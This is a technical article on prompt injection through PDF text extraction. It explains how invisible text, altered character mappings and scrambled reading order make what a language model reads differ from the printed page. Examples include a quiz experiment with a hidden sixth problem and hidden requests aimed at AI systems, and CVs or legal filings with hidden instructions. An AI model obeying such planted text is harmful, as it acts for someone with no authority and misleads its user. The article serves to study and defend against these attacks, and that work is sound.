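# Prompt injection through PDF text extraction: how reading order is rebuilt and where hidden content gets in

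## Why can a PDF show a person one thing and a language model another?

A Portable Document Format (PDF) file stores instructions for drawing each page so that it looks the same on any screen or printer. The file doesn't have to store the text in reading order or in a form that identifies the letters. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually works on text, so software must first turn the drawing instructions into a string of characters. If that string differs from the visible page, the model may act on words that its user never saw. Prompt injection through PDF text extraction deliberately exploits this difference to influence what the model does.

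Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, prepared two PDF versions of an Algebra II quiz. Both printed pages showed five questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge, and a comparison of the rendered pages found no visible difference. The second file also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see. This text included requests aimed at AI systems, such as one to identify the model's provider and version and another involving a cryptographic signature. It also included a sixth problem, a quadratic equation with the roots 3 and 8.

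Howard gave each file, in a fresh session, to the AI assistants Claude and Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the first file, both assistants solved the five questions and the challenge. With the second, both also correctly solved the hidden sixth problem. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the problem was in the PDF's text layer but not on the printed page. Codex included a similar note and said it treated embedded notes to AI systems as document content rather than as instructions. Neither assistant complied with the hidden signing request or visibly answered the hidden question about its identity.

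Howard had only four answer sheets, one for each assistant and version, and no control over how either assistant processed the files. The results show that this can happen, but they are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The wording of the request may also have contributed, since an assistant asked for a "complete" answer sheet has some reason to include every question it finds.

### Drawing a page and recovering its text

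The core of a PDF page is its content stream, which Adobe's PDF Reference, in *Content Streams and Resources*, defines as a series of instructions for painting text and graphics. A text-painting instruction supplies numbers called character codes. Each code selects a glyph, the drawn shape of a character, from a font, and other instructions set the glyph's coordinates. A file may place every character separately, according to *Extract Text from a PDF*, in the documentation for pypdf, a free Python library for reading PDFs.

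Suppose code 82 in some font selects an outline shaped like the letter R. Software that renders the page only has to paint that outline. An extractor, which is software that turns a PDF into a string of text, must determine which character the code stands for. It normally does this without examining the outline, using other information in the file, such as a table that the file's producer supplied or the names attached to the glyphs. That information can identify the character as something other than R.

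The clause *Extraction of Text Content* in the PDF standard, ISO 32000, distinguishes the rendered appearance of text from its "information content", which software needs for searching, indexing and exporting. Unicode, the international numbering of characters, can represent the information content but not the appearance, because its numbers identify characters, not the glyphs drawn on the page. Under the same clause, a font may lack any standard identification of its characters. Its glyphs still display, but software cannot convert them to Unicode without further information, so a person can read a page that contains no recoverable text.

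Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe rendering and extraction as two independent paths through the file. They do not regard this as a defect of the format. The separate paths support search, copying and accessibility, and PDF is older than the practice of feeding documents to language models. But the standard does not require the two paths to produce the same text.

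The standard sometimes favours a difference between what a person sees and what software extracts. Its clause on *Tagged PDF* covers files with a structure tree, an optional record of headings, paragraphs and logical order. In these files, page content includes text that a reader cannot see because something covers it, its colour matches the background or the page clips it. The standard includes this text because a text-to-speech program may read it aloud. An extractor that returns invisible text from a tagged file is therefore working as its designers intended.

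The order and structure of the text are also uncertain. In an untagged file, nothing marks a run of text as a heading or puts one column before another, according to an article from the PDF Association, the industry body for the format. Tagged files do have a semantic layer, although the pypdf documentation says PDFs have none, but the standard does not require tags. Doubrov (2026) adds in *Is PDF a problem for AI?* that existing tags can be incomplete or incorrect. Software that needs paragraphs and columns must often infer them from the position of text on the page.

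### What stands between the file and the model

The text a model receives depends on its ingestion stack, all the software between the uploaded file and the model's input. Liu and Ming sort the extractors in these stacks into three classes.

Rule-based libraries, such as pypdf, Poppler and PDFium, parse the objects in the file and look up a character for each code. The PDF standard sets out an order of methods for this lookup, but each library handles missing or ambiguous information differently, so two libraries can return different text from the same page. The pypdf documentation describes reading characters directly from the file as an advantage, because the library won't mistake a zero for a capital O, as image recognition might. But because the library never examines the shape drawn on the page, it also can't detect when that shape doesn't match the character in the file.

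Page-image readers render each page to an image and recover the content with optical character recognition (OCR) or a vision model. Because they work from the same pixels as the human reader, they are less exposed to text that exists only in the file. They are also slower than text extraction, and they make recognition errors. The PDF Association's *FAQ* on AI recommends ordinary extraction over OCR for most documents created on a computer, partly because extraction can use replacement text stored for accessibility, can reach text in annotations and is not hampered by overlapping layers of content. These reasons are sound when the file's producer is honest, but a dishonest producer can use the same features to add words that the human reader will not see.

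The remaining class consists of converters built for AI, which combine methods. Docling, a prominent example of software that prepares documents for AI, began at IBM Research Zurich. It uses models to analyze layout and interpret tables, and its structured output includes a reading order, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Launches DocLang Specification Working Group*. The boundaries between classes are loose. Liu and Ming list Docling as a hybrid among the page-image tools and reserve the AI-oriented class for products such as LlamaParse and OpenDataLoader. These products often add further processing to a rule-based library, so their tidy output can still depend on the same character lookups as pypdf's.

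Doubrov concludes that two AI systems can receive the same PDF and in effect process different documents. For the same reason, some AI services are more exposed to attack than others. Users cannot easily tell when the extracted text differs from the page, because services do not usually show the two side by side.

### Instructions and documents in one input

A person who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract thinks of the request and the contract as separate, but the model receives both in one input. Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its own rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in outside material, such as a web page, an email or a document, that a model reads while doing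 a task for someone else. The paper demonstrated attacks on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user let Bing Chat's sidebar read the current web page, instructions on that page could steer the model even if they were invisible to the user.

This is hard to prevent, as a comparison with SQL injection shows. In that older attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the contents of the field separate from the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no inherent distinction between instructions and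 data. Developers can label the document as data or train the model to prioritise the developers' instructions. David C sees these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the problem.

Howard's quiz suggests that the overlay gives some protection, since both assistants ignored the hidden commands. But a trained tendency to ignore commands is a weaker protection than a parameterised query, which works regardless of what the attacker writes.

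*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a benchmark of files with hidden instructions, points out that reducing a PDF to plain text can discard the coordinates, rendering settings and font evidence that would show that a passage was never visible. A hidden sentence and a printed one then look alike to the model. Howard's assistants evidently received more than plain text, because their answer sheets distinguished the text layer from the printed page. With simpler PDF-reading software, they might not have been able to tell the two apart.

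### What the attacker controls

Liu and Ming assume an attacker who controls only the PDF. The attacker cannot see or alter the model, its standing instructions or the software that processes the file, and does not write the user's request. Many people who send PDFs are in this position. Suppliers send invoices to companies that process them automatically, and researchers submit manuscripts to journals whose reviewers may use AI. In *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Koebler (2026) reported a legal filing with hidden instructions for AI systems to side with the person who submitted it. Some systems also index outside documents in advance and retrieve passages when a question calls for them, so an attacker's file may sit unread for months before it has any effect.

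An attacker does not know which extractor will process a file, and a file that misleads one extractor may have no effect on another. But several common rule-based libraries are free to download, so the attacker can check in advance what they return.

### Obeying a command and believing a falsehood

Attackers can use hidden text to plant commands, or to plant false content that the model then repeats as part of the document. In David C's example, a candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the screening system to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give one. In *Invisible Ink*, a presentation for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) judged such blunt commands simple to detect and turned to subtler additions, such as hidden text that pads out a candidate's experience or embellishes job titles. These additions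 give the model no instructions. It compares the CV with the requirements, as the employer asked, but reaches a bad result because the CV in its input differs from the one on the page.

Greshake and colleagues had already listed "manipulated content" as a threat, but mainly with injected prompts in mind that lead a model to summarise its sources wrongly. Liu and Ming study the case in which the model can summarise its input accurately and still mislead the user. The planted strings in their tests were harmless factual claims or answers to questions, with no commands among them, and their definition of failure makes no reference to obedience. For a document *D*, let *V(D)* be the set of claims that a human can see on the page, and let *Xₑ(D)* be the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. Two conditions must hold:

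- Soundness: *Xₑ(D)* contains no material claim that is absent from *V(D)* or contradicts it.
- Completeness: *Xₑ(D)* omits no claim in *V(D)* whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the answer to a question or the facts that belong in a summary. An attack can therefore succeed by adding, contradicting or removing a material claim. The subscript *e* specifies the extractor because the same contract may satisfy both conditions with one extractor and violate them with another. Nobody can certify a file as safe without knowing what software will read it.

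The distinction affects which defences can work. A model that reliably ignores commands in documents can still be misled by a false invoice total, which is not a command. Howard's sixth problem doesn't fit neatly into either type of harm, because it contained neither an order to an AI system nor a false statement. It still added to the assistants' task, because the user had asked them to answer whatever the quiz contained.

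### Three routes to a different text

Liu and Ming catalogue 25 extraction gaps, which are repeatable differences between what a PDF page shows and what an extractor returns. Each gap appeared in at least one of the 16 processing stacks they tested. From the perspective of someone reading the page, the gaps arise in three ways.

A PDF can contain hidden text, which the extractor returns even though the rendered page does not show it. Howard's extra problem was hidden this way. The extractor can also return visible words in an order that no reader would follow, which can attach a figure in one column to the wrong label in another. Howard's second file also reversed two of the visible questions in the underlying stream, though both assistants answered them in the printed order. Finally, the extractor can return a different word from the one on the page, either because the file declares a replacement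 or because the font information is missing or faulty and the extractor guesses. Reordering and altered decoding require no hidden text, so a filter that searches for invisible words will not detect them.

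## How are characters and words recovered from drawing commands?

To turn a content stream into text, an extractor has to identify the characters and find where each word ends. It calculates some of this and guesses the rest, even in a file nobody has tampered with.

### The commands that place text

In a content stream, values come before the command that uses them. The stream below prints "Hamlet" and, on the next line, "To be". The PDF Association's cheat sheet of PDF operators (2023) lists every command in the stream.

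```
BT
/F1 10 Tf
1 0 0 1 72 712 Tm
(Hamlet) Tj
0 -12 Td
[ (T) 80 (o) -333 (be) ] TJ
ET
```

BT and ET open and close a block of text. Tf selects a font and a size, here 10 points (a point is 1/72 of an inch). F1 is a label that the page's resource list links to an actual font.

Tm sets the text matrix, six numbers that control the position, scale and rotation of the text. The first four, 1 0 0 1, leave the text upright and at its normal size. The last two start the text 72 points from the left edge and 712 points from the bottom of an ordinary page. Tj then paints a glyph for each code in its string, advancing the text position after each one.

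Td starts a new line at an offset from the start of the current line, so 0 -12 puts the next text 12 points below the H of "Hamlet". TJ paints strings as Tj does, but it takes an array that can also contain numbers between the strings. Each number shifts the next glyph by that many thousandths of the font size. In ordinary horizontal text, a positive number moves the glyph left and a negative one moves it right.

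Different streams can paint the same page. A font size of 1 with a text matrix that begins 10 0 0 10 gives the same letters as a font size of 10 with 1 0 0 1, so an extractor that needs the real type size has to multiply the font size by the matrix and apply any scaling of the whole page. A producer can also give every glyph its own Tj command and issue the commands in any order. The standard's clause on text objects, which hellowac's *9.4 文本对象* transcribes in Chinese and English, specifies that how glyphs are grouped into strings does not affect the display. Notes in the same clause say that the grouping can change the extracted text, and they recommend, but do not require, that producers use long strings in natural reading order because extraction then works much better.

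### How far each glyph moves the text

To find the gaps between words, an extractor first has to know where every glyph starts and ends. For horizontal text, the clause gives the movement after each glyph as:

`t_x = ((w0 − T_j/1000) × T_fs + T_c + T_w) × T_h`

The symbols have these meanings:

- `t_x` is the distance from the start of one glyph to the start of the next, before the text matrix scales or rotates it.
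- `w0` is the glyph's own width, as a fraction of the font size.
- `T_j` is the number that follows the glyph in a TJ array, or zero if there is none. It is not the Tj command, despite the name.
- `T_fs` is the font size set by Tf.
- `T_c` is the character spacing, an extra distance after every glyph.
- `T_w` is the word spacing, an extra distance after a space character. According to MonkeyBread Software's *DynaPDF Manual*, the guide to a PDF programming library, it applies only in simple fonts, which use one byte for each code.
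- `T_h` is the horizontal scaling, which stretches or squeezes the text. A file gives it as a percentage, but the formula needs a ratio, so 100 per cent becomes 1.0. The PDF Association's *9. Text*, a set of corrections to the standard, rewrote the definition to make this explicit.

The extractor adds `t_x` to the current position, through the text matrix, and repeats the calculation for the next glyph.

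The array in the example can now be worked through with real widths. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, a study of redacted PDFs, list the widths of letters in Microsoft's Times New Roman. T is 1,251 units wide and o is 1,024, on a scale where 2,048 units equal the font size, so `w0` is 0.611 for T and 0.5 for o. With no extra spacing and no stretching, the movements at 10 points are:

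- after T: (0.611 − 0.080) × 10 = 5.31 points
- after o: (0.5 + 0.333) × 10 = 8.33 points

Without the adjustments they would have been 6.11 and 5.00 points. The 80 therefore moves the o back by 0.8 points, and the −333 moves the b forward by 3.33 points.

The pull is kerning, which adjusts the space between certain pairs of letters so that the spacing looks even. The arms of a T leave empty space beneath them, so a lowercase o after it looks too far away unless it is moved closer. The push makes the gap between two words. The reader sees "To be" with an ordinary space, but the stream contains no space character.

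Some adjustments in a TJ array only correct rounding errors. Bland and colleagues reverse-engineered the "Save as PDF" command in Microsoft Word and found that Word's internal letter widths do not quite match those of the font it embeds in the file. The error builds up along the line until Word corrects it with a small shift. Google Docs exports text with no shifts. A number in a TJ array may therefore tighten a pair of letters, correct a rounding error or separate two words, and an extractor has to distinguish these cases mostly by the number's size.

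### Where a space goes

The extractor pdfminer.six, a free Python library, draws a box around each glyph and inserts a space between neighbouring glyphs on a line if the distance between their boxes exceeds the `word_margin` setting. The default is 0.1, according to pdfminer.six's *Composable API*.

The pdfminer.six documentation is inconsistent about what to multiply by 0.1. The API page gives the character's width, while the guide *Converting a PDF file to text* gives the "maximum width or height of the new character", which most naturally means the larger of the two. The b in "To be" is 5 points wide, and its box is about 10 points high if its height matches the font size, so the threshold is 0.5 points under the API page's definition and about 1 point under the guide's.

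The 3.33-point gap before the b exceeds both, so pdfminer.six inserts a space there. The o's box begins 0.8 points before the T's box ends, so the library inserts nothing between those letters. It returns "To be", which is correct.

The two readings give different results for text with slightly wider letter spacing. Suppose a heading has 10-point capitals, each 6 points wide, with an extra 0.8 points between letters. If the threshold depends on width, it is 0.6 points and the extracted heading has a space between every letter, whereas a threshold that depends on height is about 1 point and keeps the heading's words intact.

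A PDF string can contain a code for a space, and word spacing exists to widen such spaces. The guide therefore goes too far when it explains the rule by claiming that PDF "has no notion of the space character". But a producer doesn't have to include space codes, so an extractor has to handle files that store spaces, files that leave only gaps, and files that do both.

Other libraries use similar rules. A copy of Poppler's code in the repository of Skia, a graphics library, starts a new word at a gap of more than 0.1 or an overlap of more than 0.2. No single threshold suits every page, because one that is too low splits words with loose letter spacing and one that is too high joins words in tightly set lines. According to the DynaPDF manual published by MonkeyBread Software, the library's default space width can be too large for a condensed font, which has narrow word gaps. Text that appears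 on the page as "now here" is then extracted as "nowhere".

According to the same manual, many PDF drivers kern text with position commands instead of TJ arrays, which breaks a word into several pieces of text. The extractor must then use coordinates to decide whether the pieces share a line before it can decide whether they form a word. Rotated text requires further calculation.

Scanned documents have the same problem. OCR programs often add a layer of recognised text to the PDF so that people can search and copy it. In a GitHub discussion about Tesseract, a free OCR program, a contributor explained that the recogniser finds words but not the spaces between them. Tesseract adds spaces when it writes the PDF because words otherwise commonly run together when someone copies the text. The contributor singled out Apple's viewer for this fault.

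### From character codes to Unicode

An extractor must map character codes to characters before it can make use of positions and gaps. The PDF standard's clause on text extraction, as transcribed in hellowac's *9.10 文本内容提取*, ranks the methods for doing this by priority.

The extractor first checks the font for a ToUnicode map, an optional table that pairs character codes with Unicode characters. If the font has one, the extractor uses it and doesn't need to consult anything else about the font, so a false map changes the extracted words without changing how the page looks.

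Without a map, the method depends on the kind of font. A simple font may use a standard encoding, which links each code to a glyph name such as "R" or "eacute". It may also list its own differences from that encoding. The extractor finds the name for the code and looks it up in the Adobe Glyph List, a public table that gives the Unicode character for each name. For example, code 82 in a standard Latin encoding has the name "R", which the table maps to the letter R.

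Composite fonts can use several bytes for each code and often hold Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. To decode them, the extractor first converts each code to a character identifier, a number in a published collection such as Adobe-Japan1, then uses another table to convert that number to Unicode. This works only if the font uses one of the known collections. Many composite fonts, including the clause's own example, instead use codes that only give a glyph's position in the font file. Without a ToUnicode map, these fonts contain no information about which characters their glyphs represent.

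If the listed methods fail, the clause says that the character cannot be determined and lets the software choose one. Extractors commonly treat the raw code as if it were a Unicode number, which Liu and Ming describe as a final step, although the clause contains no such rule. For example, one function in PDFium's source code substitutes the raw code whenever the Unicode lookup returns nothing.

When an extractor reads character codes as Unicode numbers, the result depends on how the producer numbered the glyphs. If the producer kept the usual numbers for Latin letters, code 82 correctly becomes R. But if it numbered the glyphs in the order the document first used them, "Hamlet" might have the codes 1 to 6. Unicode assigns these numbers to invisible control characters, so the extracted text contains those where the reader sees the name.

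Liu and Ming also tested composite fonts that lacked various pieces of descriptive data. The pages still displayed properly, but only some extractors returned the visible text. Others returned unrelated characters, returned nothing, or reported an error. Adobe Acrobat failed to export any text from several of these files.

One of these failures involved reading single-byte codes in pairs. The letters "Re" have the byte values 52 and 65 in hexadecimal. An extractor that reads them as one two-byte code gets 5265, which is the Unicode number of a Chinese character. A short English phrase can turn into Chinese text with half as many characters as the original, while the page still displays English.

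Programs also differ in how they handle ActualText, an attribute that supplies replacement text for a marked piece of content and can bypass the font lookup. In Liu and Ming's tests, five of the ten programs that can both render pages and extract text returned the replacement text. None of the six text-extraction pipelines, which included pypdf and pdfminer, returned it.

Missing mappings also occur without any attack. The PDF Association's *G2_F01 Special character missing Unicode mapping*, a test case last updated in November 2025, treats a special character without a mapping as a failure. The standard requires tagged files, but not untagged ones, to support at least one of the listed methods.

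### Ligatures, hyphens and doubled letters

Even a correct lookup can produce text that a search will miss. A ligature is a single glyph for two or more letters, such as the joined ff in many typefaces. The standard's example of a ToUnicode map converts an ff glyph to two ordinary letters, while a real file in pypdf's *CMaps* maps code 27 to U+FB00, a single Unicode character for the ligature itself. Both maps are legitimate, and the printed word looks right with either. But a program that searches for "office" letter by letter will not find it in text that contains the ligature character, unless it first converts such characters to plain letters. If the font has no mapping for the ligature, the extracted word may lose those letters and become "oice".

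Hyphens at the ends of lines are harder to repair. When a typesetting program breaks "information" across two lines, it paints a hyphen after the first part, so a literal extraction gives "infor-" and "mation". An extractor can delete the hyphen and join the parts, but the same rule turns "long-term" into "longterm" if the line breaks at its hyphen. In tagged files, the standard requires producers to use a soft hyphen, a separate Unicode character, for a hyphen that exists only because of the line break. In other files, the extractor may have to use a dictionary or guess.

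Doubled letters in extracted text come from an old way of imitating bold type. Some programs paint a word twice, shifting the second copy a fraction of a point to one side to make the strokes look thicker. Where a reader sees one bold "Total", an extractor that follows the stream outputs the word twice, and one that sorts characters by position may return "TToottaall". An extractor can avoid this by discarding any character that nearly coincides with an identical one, but if the tolerance is too large, it may also delete a real double letter in narrow type. PDF has a cleaner method, a text rendering mode that fills each glyph and then draws its outline, which makes the type look heavier without repeating the string.

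Most readers can easily read past a stray ligature or a missing space, and a language model often can too. Damaged names, codes and amounts of money are harder for the model to correct, because the surrounding words may not show what the characters should have been.

### What a plain string leaves out

PDFium's test file *text_render_mode.pdf* prints the word "fill" in solid letters and "stroke" in outlined ones. In the content stream, both words are ordinary strings drawn by the Tj command. A separate command, Tr, sets the text rendering mode to 0 before "fill" and 1 before "stroke". An extractor that outputs only the strings loses this difference in appearance.

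Most of a word's appearance depends on the graphics state, a set of current values that a PDF renderer maintains. These include the colour and the clipping path, the boundary outside which nothing appears. A command to show text uses the values that earlier commands have set, and the string itself contains none of them. VeryPDF's *Graphics*, a copy of a chapter from Adobe's PDF manual, describes these values as "implicit operands" of the painting commands.

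| Visual fact | Where the PDF sets it | What can go wrong in a plain string |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A colour command before the text | A loss printed in red without a minus sign reads as a gain |
| Opacity | A graphics-state setting | A faint "DRAFT" watermark becomes a word in the body text |
| Clipping | A clipping path | The cut-off end of a long table entry reappears in full |
| Render mode | The Tr command | Solid, outlined and invisible letters all read the same |

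Text drawn in mode 3, one of the eight rendering modes, is invisible, but people can still select and search it, according to the PDF Association's cheat sheet. Under the association's corrections to the standard, this text moves the text position exactly as visible text does. So does text in mode 7, which uses the letters only as a clipping shape. The advance formula therefore gives invisible words normal widths and gaps, so an extractor that examines only codes and positions cannot distinguish them from visible words.

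Losing formatting during extraction can change the meaning of visible text. A producer can print 10³ by raising a small 3 above the line, but its character code still stands for an ordinary 3, so the extracted text may read "103". Strikethrough can also be lost. The standard defines nine settings that affect only text, which hellowac's *9.3 文本状态参数和操作* lists, and none of them is a strikethrough, so a producer usually draws the line as a separate shape. The text extracted from a marked-up contract can then include a deleted price next to its replacement, as if both still applied.

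An extractor that ignores shapes misses the black boxes that mark redactions, where confidential text has been covered or removed. Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools. Two simply drew a black box over the words, which an extractor can still read. Most of the others deleted the words and put one large shift in their place, so that the rest of the line stayed where it was. An extractor may turn that shift into an ordinary space. The reader then sees a black box in the middle of the sentence, but the model may get a sentence with no sign that anything was deleted.

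Extractors can preserve some of this information. While pdfminer.six analyses a page, it keeps each character as an object with its own position and uses a different type of object for the spaces and line breaks it adds. A program that works with these objects can tell a stored space from an inferred one. This distinction is lost in plain text output because both kinds of space become the same character.

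## How are lines, columns and reading order rebuilt?

After identifying and locating the characters on a page, an extractor still has to put them in reading order. A person reading a two-column article finishes the left column before starting the right one. The content stream may store the text in that order, line by line across both columns, or in some other order.

*Segmentation Of Layout-Based Documents* (Kempf, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, uses a two-column page of Tolkien's verse about the rings of power to show what happens when an extractor reads straight across the gap between columns. A search for "under the sky" may miss the phrase on the page, and a search for "under of Mordor" may succeed, although no reader would put those words together.

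Extractors have four main ways to choose a reading order: keep the order of the stream, calculate an order from the positions of the text, follow the structure tree, or predict the order with a trained model. Each method depends on the file's producer having done some part of the work honestly.

### Why the standard leaves the order free

The commands in a content stream paint objects one after another, and their order changes how the page looks only where objects overlap. Words that do not overlap can be painted in any order, so the PDF standard has no visual reason to require a particular text order. Its notes only recommend natural reading order.

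Apryse, which sells PDF software, warns in its documentation page *Extracting text from a PDF on Server/Desktop* that the ISO standard defines no reading order for text extraction, so different vendors' products return somewhat different text.

A strange stream order is weak evidence of an attack, because programs often have innocent reasons for writing text out of order. Liu and Ming observe that the stream often reflects how a program generated the file, not how a person should read it. For example, a program may add page headers after finishing the rest of the document. *Recipes*, part of the documentation for the Python library PyMuPDF, explains that a viewer shows such a header in the right place, but extraction returns it at the end of the page's text. An article by Hannah Bast and Claudius Korzen, whose first page Kempf reproduces, reports that two-column PDFs often alternate between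 lines from the left and right columns.

### Keeping the order of the stream

The simplest extractors output text in the order of the commands that paint it. This is the default in PDFBox, a free Java library. Apache PDFBox's *Class PDFTextStripper* explains that PDF, unlike HTML, does not require text to be in any particular order, so the order depends on the software that produced the file. MuPDF also outputs text in this order by default when called from Python. PyMuPDF's *Appendix 1* calls it the "original order" and warns that it may differ from natural reading order.

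pypdf's default mode also appears to follow the order of the stream. In the pypdf discussion *Text Extraction Improvements*, a user described extracting text from files produced by Epic, a large American medical-records system. The text came out in the order of the text-showing commands, with almost no space between items that were side by side on the page. In a table of test results, that could put a value next to the wrong label.

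If a word processor writes out the whole left column before the right one, an extractor that follows stream order gets the columns right without having to detect them, so a narrow gap between columns or an oddly shaped picture doesn't affect the result. But this works only if the producer wrote the text in reading order, and the visible page doesn't show whether it did.

Even these extractors use some geometry to find where lines and paragraphs begin. PDFBox, for instance, can start a new paragraph when the vertical gap between lines exceeds a set multiple of the character height, or when a line's indent exceeds a set number of space widths. These rules add breaks to the text but don't change its order.

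The PDFium source code goes slightly further, collecting consecutive pieces of text at about the same height and sorting them from left to right. It compares the last character of one piece with the first character of the next, and allows a vertical difference of up to half the width of the wider character. If the difference is larger, PDFium outputs what it has collected and starts a new group.

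This repairs a line whose pieces the producer drew out of order, as long as no text from another line comes between them. It does not rearrange lines or columns, so if the stream alternates between columns, PDFium's output does too.

By default, Poppler's command-line program, pdftotext, tries to "undo" the physical layout of columns and hyphenation and output the text in reading order, according to its manual, Oracle's *pdftotext*. The `-raw` option keeps the stream order instead. The manual calls this a hack that often removes column formatting, and no longer recommends it.

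| Library | Default order | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| pypdf | Stream order | `extraction_mode="layout"` imitates the page in fixed-width text |
| PDFBox | Stream order | `setSortByPosition(true)` sorts from left to right and top to bottom |
| MuPDF, through PyMuPDF | Stream order | `sort=True` sorts from top left to bottom right |
| PDFium | Stream order, with consecutive pieces of a line sorted from left to right | The calling program can sort the characters by their coordinates |
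| Poppler's pdftotext | Reading order, rebuilt from the layout | `-raw` keeps stream order and `-layout` keeps the physical layout |
| pdfminer.six | Order calculated from positions | `boxes_flow` changes the weight of horizontal and vertical position |

Turning on a layout option can make the extracted text worse. The pypdf documentation includes a test page with text in four orientations. The default mode returns one phrase in the correct order, "written up from bottom", but the layout mode returns "from bottom upwritten".

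### Sorting by position

The most obvious use of coordinates is to sort text from top to bottom, and from left to right when two pieces are at the same height. This puts a header that was drawn late back at the top of the page, but it also mixes together text from side-by-side columns.

A user of Apache Tika, a text extraction program that uses PDFBox, ran into this problem with an academic paper. Tika had turned on PDFBox's position sorting, and the output mixed text from different columns. According to the bug report, restoring PDFBox's default would fix this by keeping the text in stream order, the order in which the PDF's producer wrote it.

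In a request about Apache PDFBox's *PDFTextStripper*, a user who processed large numbers of medical PDFs reported that some files produced characters out of order without sorting, while sorting sometimes misplaced superscripts and subscripts. A raised character can sit at a different height from the rest of its line, so sorting by height may move it before or after its neighbours.

Sorting text by its height on the page can mix lines from different columns, as two tests in the source code of PDF Oxide, a Rust PDF library, show. The function sorts blocks of text by height and treats blocks within 5 units of each other as being on the same line. For two columns of two lines each, the expected order is the first line of column one, the first line of column two, the second line of column one and then the second line of column two. The other test uses a grid of four cells, and the expected order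 is again row by row.

Row-by-row order is correct for a table but not for an article, even though the two layouts differ only in the distance between the left and right blocks (100 units in the grid, 300 in the columns). Coordinates alone do not establish whether neighbouring pieces of text belong to a row or to separate columns, so a better geometric method needs further clues, such as the width of the gap or the alignment of the lines.

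### How pdfminer.six builds up the page

The library pdfminer.six groups characters into lines and lines into boxes, then repeatedly merges boxes until they form a tree. Its source code contains the exact tests for each stage, and its default settings match the official documentation.

#### Characters to lines

The code goes through the characters in stream order and compares each one with the character immediately before it. It puts both on the same horizontal line if they meet two conditions:

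- Their boxes overlap vertically by more than `line_overlap` times the height of the shorter box. The default is 0.5, so two boxes 10 points high must overlap by more than 5 points.
- The horizontal distance between them is less than `char_margin` times the width of the wider box. The default is 2.0.

Suppose every glyph is 5 points wide, which makes the limit for horizontal distance 10 points, and a page has two columns separated by a blank gutter 9 points wide. If the stream goes from the end of a left-hand line to the start of the line beside it, pdfminer.six joins the two. The gap also exceeds the word-spacing threshold, so the output has an ordinary space where the gutter was. An 18-point gutter exceeds the distance limit, so the right-hand text starts a new line.

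pdfminer.six groups characters into lines by their geometry, but the result still depends partly on stream order. The width of the gutter between columns matters only when the stream crosses it. If the producer painted the whole left column first, the next character after a left-hand line is at the start of the line below. The two characters' boxes do not overlap vertically, so pdfminer.six starts a new line however narrow the gutter is.

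Real glyphs also vary in width. The limit rises to 16 points if the character on one side of the gutter is an 8-point-wide m, and falls to 6 points if the characters on both sides are 3 points wide, like an i and an l. A 9-point gutter can therefore go undetected in one row of a page and be detected in the next.

pdfminer.six adds each new character to the end of a line without sorting, even if that character lies to the left of the previous one. The documentation is inconsistent about word spacing, but the source code matches the guide and multiplies `word_margin` by the larger of the new character's width and height.

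#### Lines to boxes

To find a line's neighbours, pdfminer.six multiplies the line's height by `line_margin` (0.5 by default) to get a distance *d*. It then searches the line's area plus a strip of height *d* above and below. Another line in that area counts as a neighbour if its height differs by no more than *d* and its left edge, right edge or centre is within *d* of the first line's. This test is stricter than the one described in the pdfminer.six guide, which mentions only horizontal overlap and vertical closeness.

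For lines 10 points high, *d* is 5 points. Lines in a paragraph might have 2 points between them, so pdfminer.six puts them in the same box. An 8-point gap before the next paragraph starts a new box. Within each box, the code sorts the lines by their top edges, highest first.

This rule can join columns that the line stage kept apart. If a full-width line of body text sits 2 points above two columns, its left edge lines up with the left column and its right edge with the right column, so it counts as a neighbour of the first line in each. Those lines have their own neighbours below them, so the code merges all the connected lines into a single box and sorts them by height on the page. The output then alternates between the columns, even if the gutter is wide and the stream is in the correct reading order. A little extra space below the full-width line would prevent this.

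#### Boxes to reading order

The final stage merges boxes in pairs, starting with the pair that wastes the least area:

`wasted area = area of the rectangle enclosing both boxes − area of the first box − area of the second box`

If a third box lies in the rectangle enclosing two boxes, the code merges those two only after it has merged the pairs with nothing between them. It treats each merged pair as a new object and repeats the process until one group contains the whole page.

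Take a page with a heading above two equal columns. Measured from the bottom left of the page, in points, the boxes have these positions:

| Box | Left | Right | Bottom | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 72 | 540 | 620 | 644 |
| Left column | 72 | 297 | 72 | 600 |
| Right column | 315 | 540 | 72 | 600 |

A rectangle around both columns wastes only the gutter, which is 18 × 528 = 9,504 square points. A rectangle around the heading and the left column also takes in the right column and wastes 137,664 square points. The columns therefore merge first, then the heading joins them.

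Within each merged pair, pdfminer.six sorts the two members by this key, with the lower value first:

`key = (1 − boxes_flow) × x0 − (1 + boxes_flow) × (y0 + y1)`

Here `x0` is the left edge, and `y0` and `y1` are the bottom and top edges. According to the pdfminer.six documentation, `boxes_flow` can range from −1, where only horizontal position matters, to +1, where only vertical position matters. At the default of 0.5, the keys are −1,860 for the heading, −972 for the left column and −850.5 for the right column, which puts them in the correct order.

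If the article ends partway down the right column, so that the column's bottom edge is at 400 instead of 72, the average height of its top and bottom edges rises and its key falls to −1,342.5. The left column's key is still −972, so pdfminer.six returns the short right column first. The reader sees an ordinary last page, but a model receives the end of the article before the text that leads up to it.

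A `boxes_flow` value below about −0.15 would put these two columns in the right order. Turning off this stage by setting `boxes_flow` to `None` would not help, because the code then sorts horizontal boxes by their bottom edges, highest first, and the short right column still comes before the left one.

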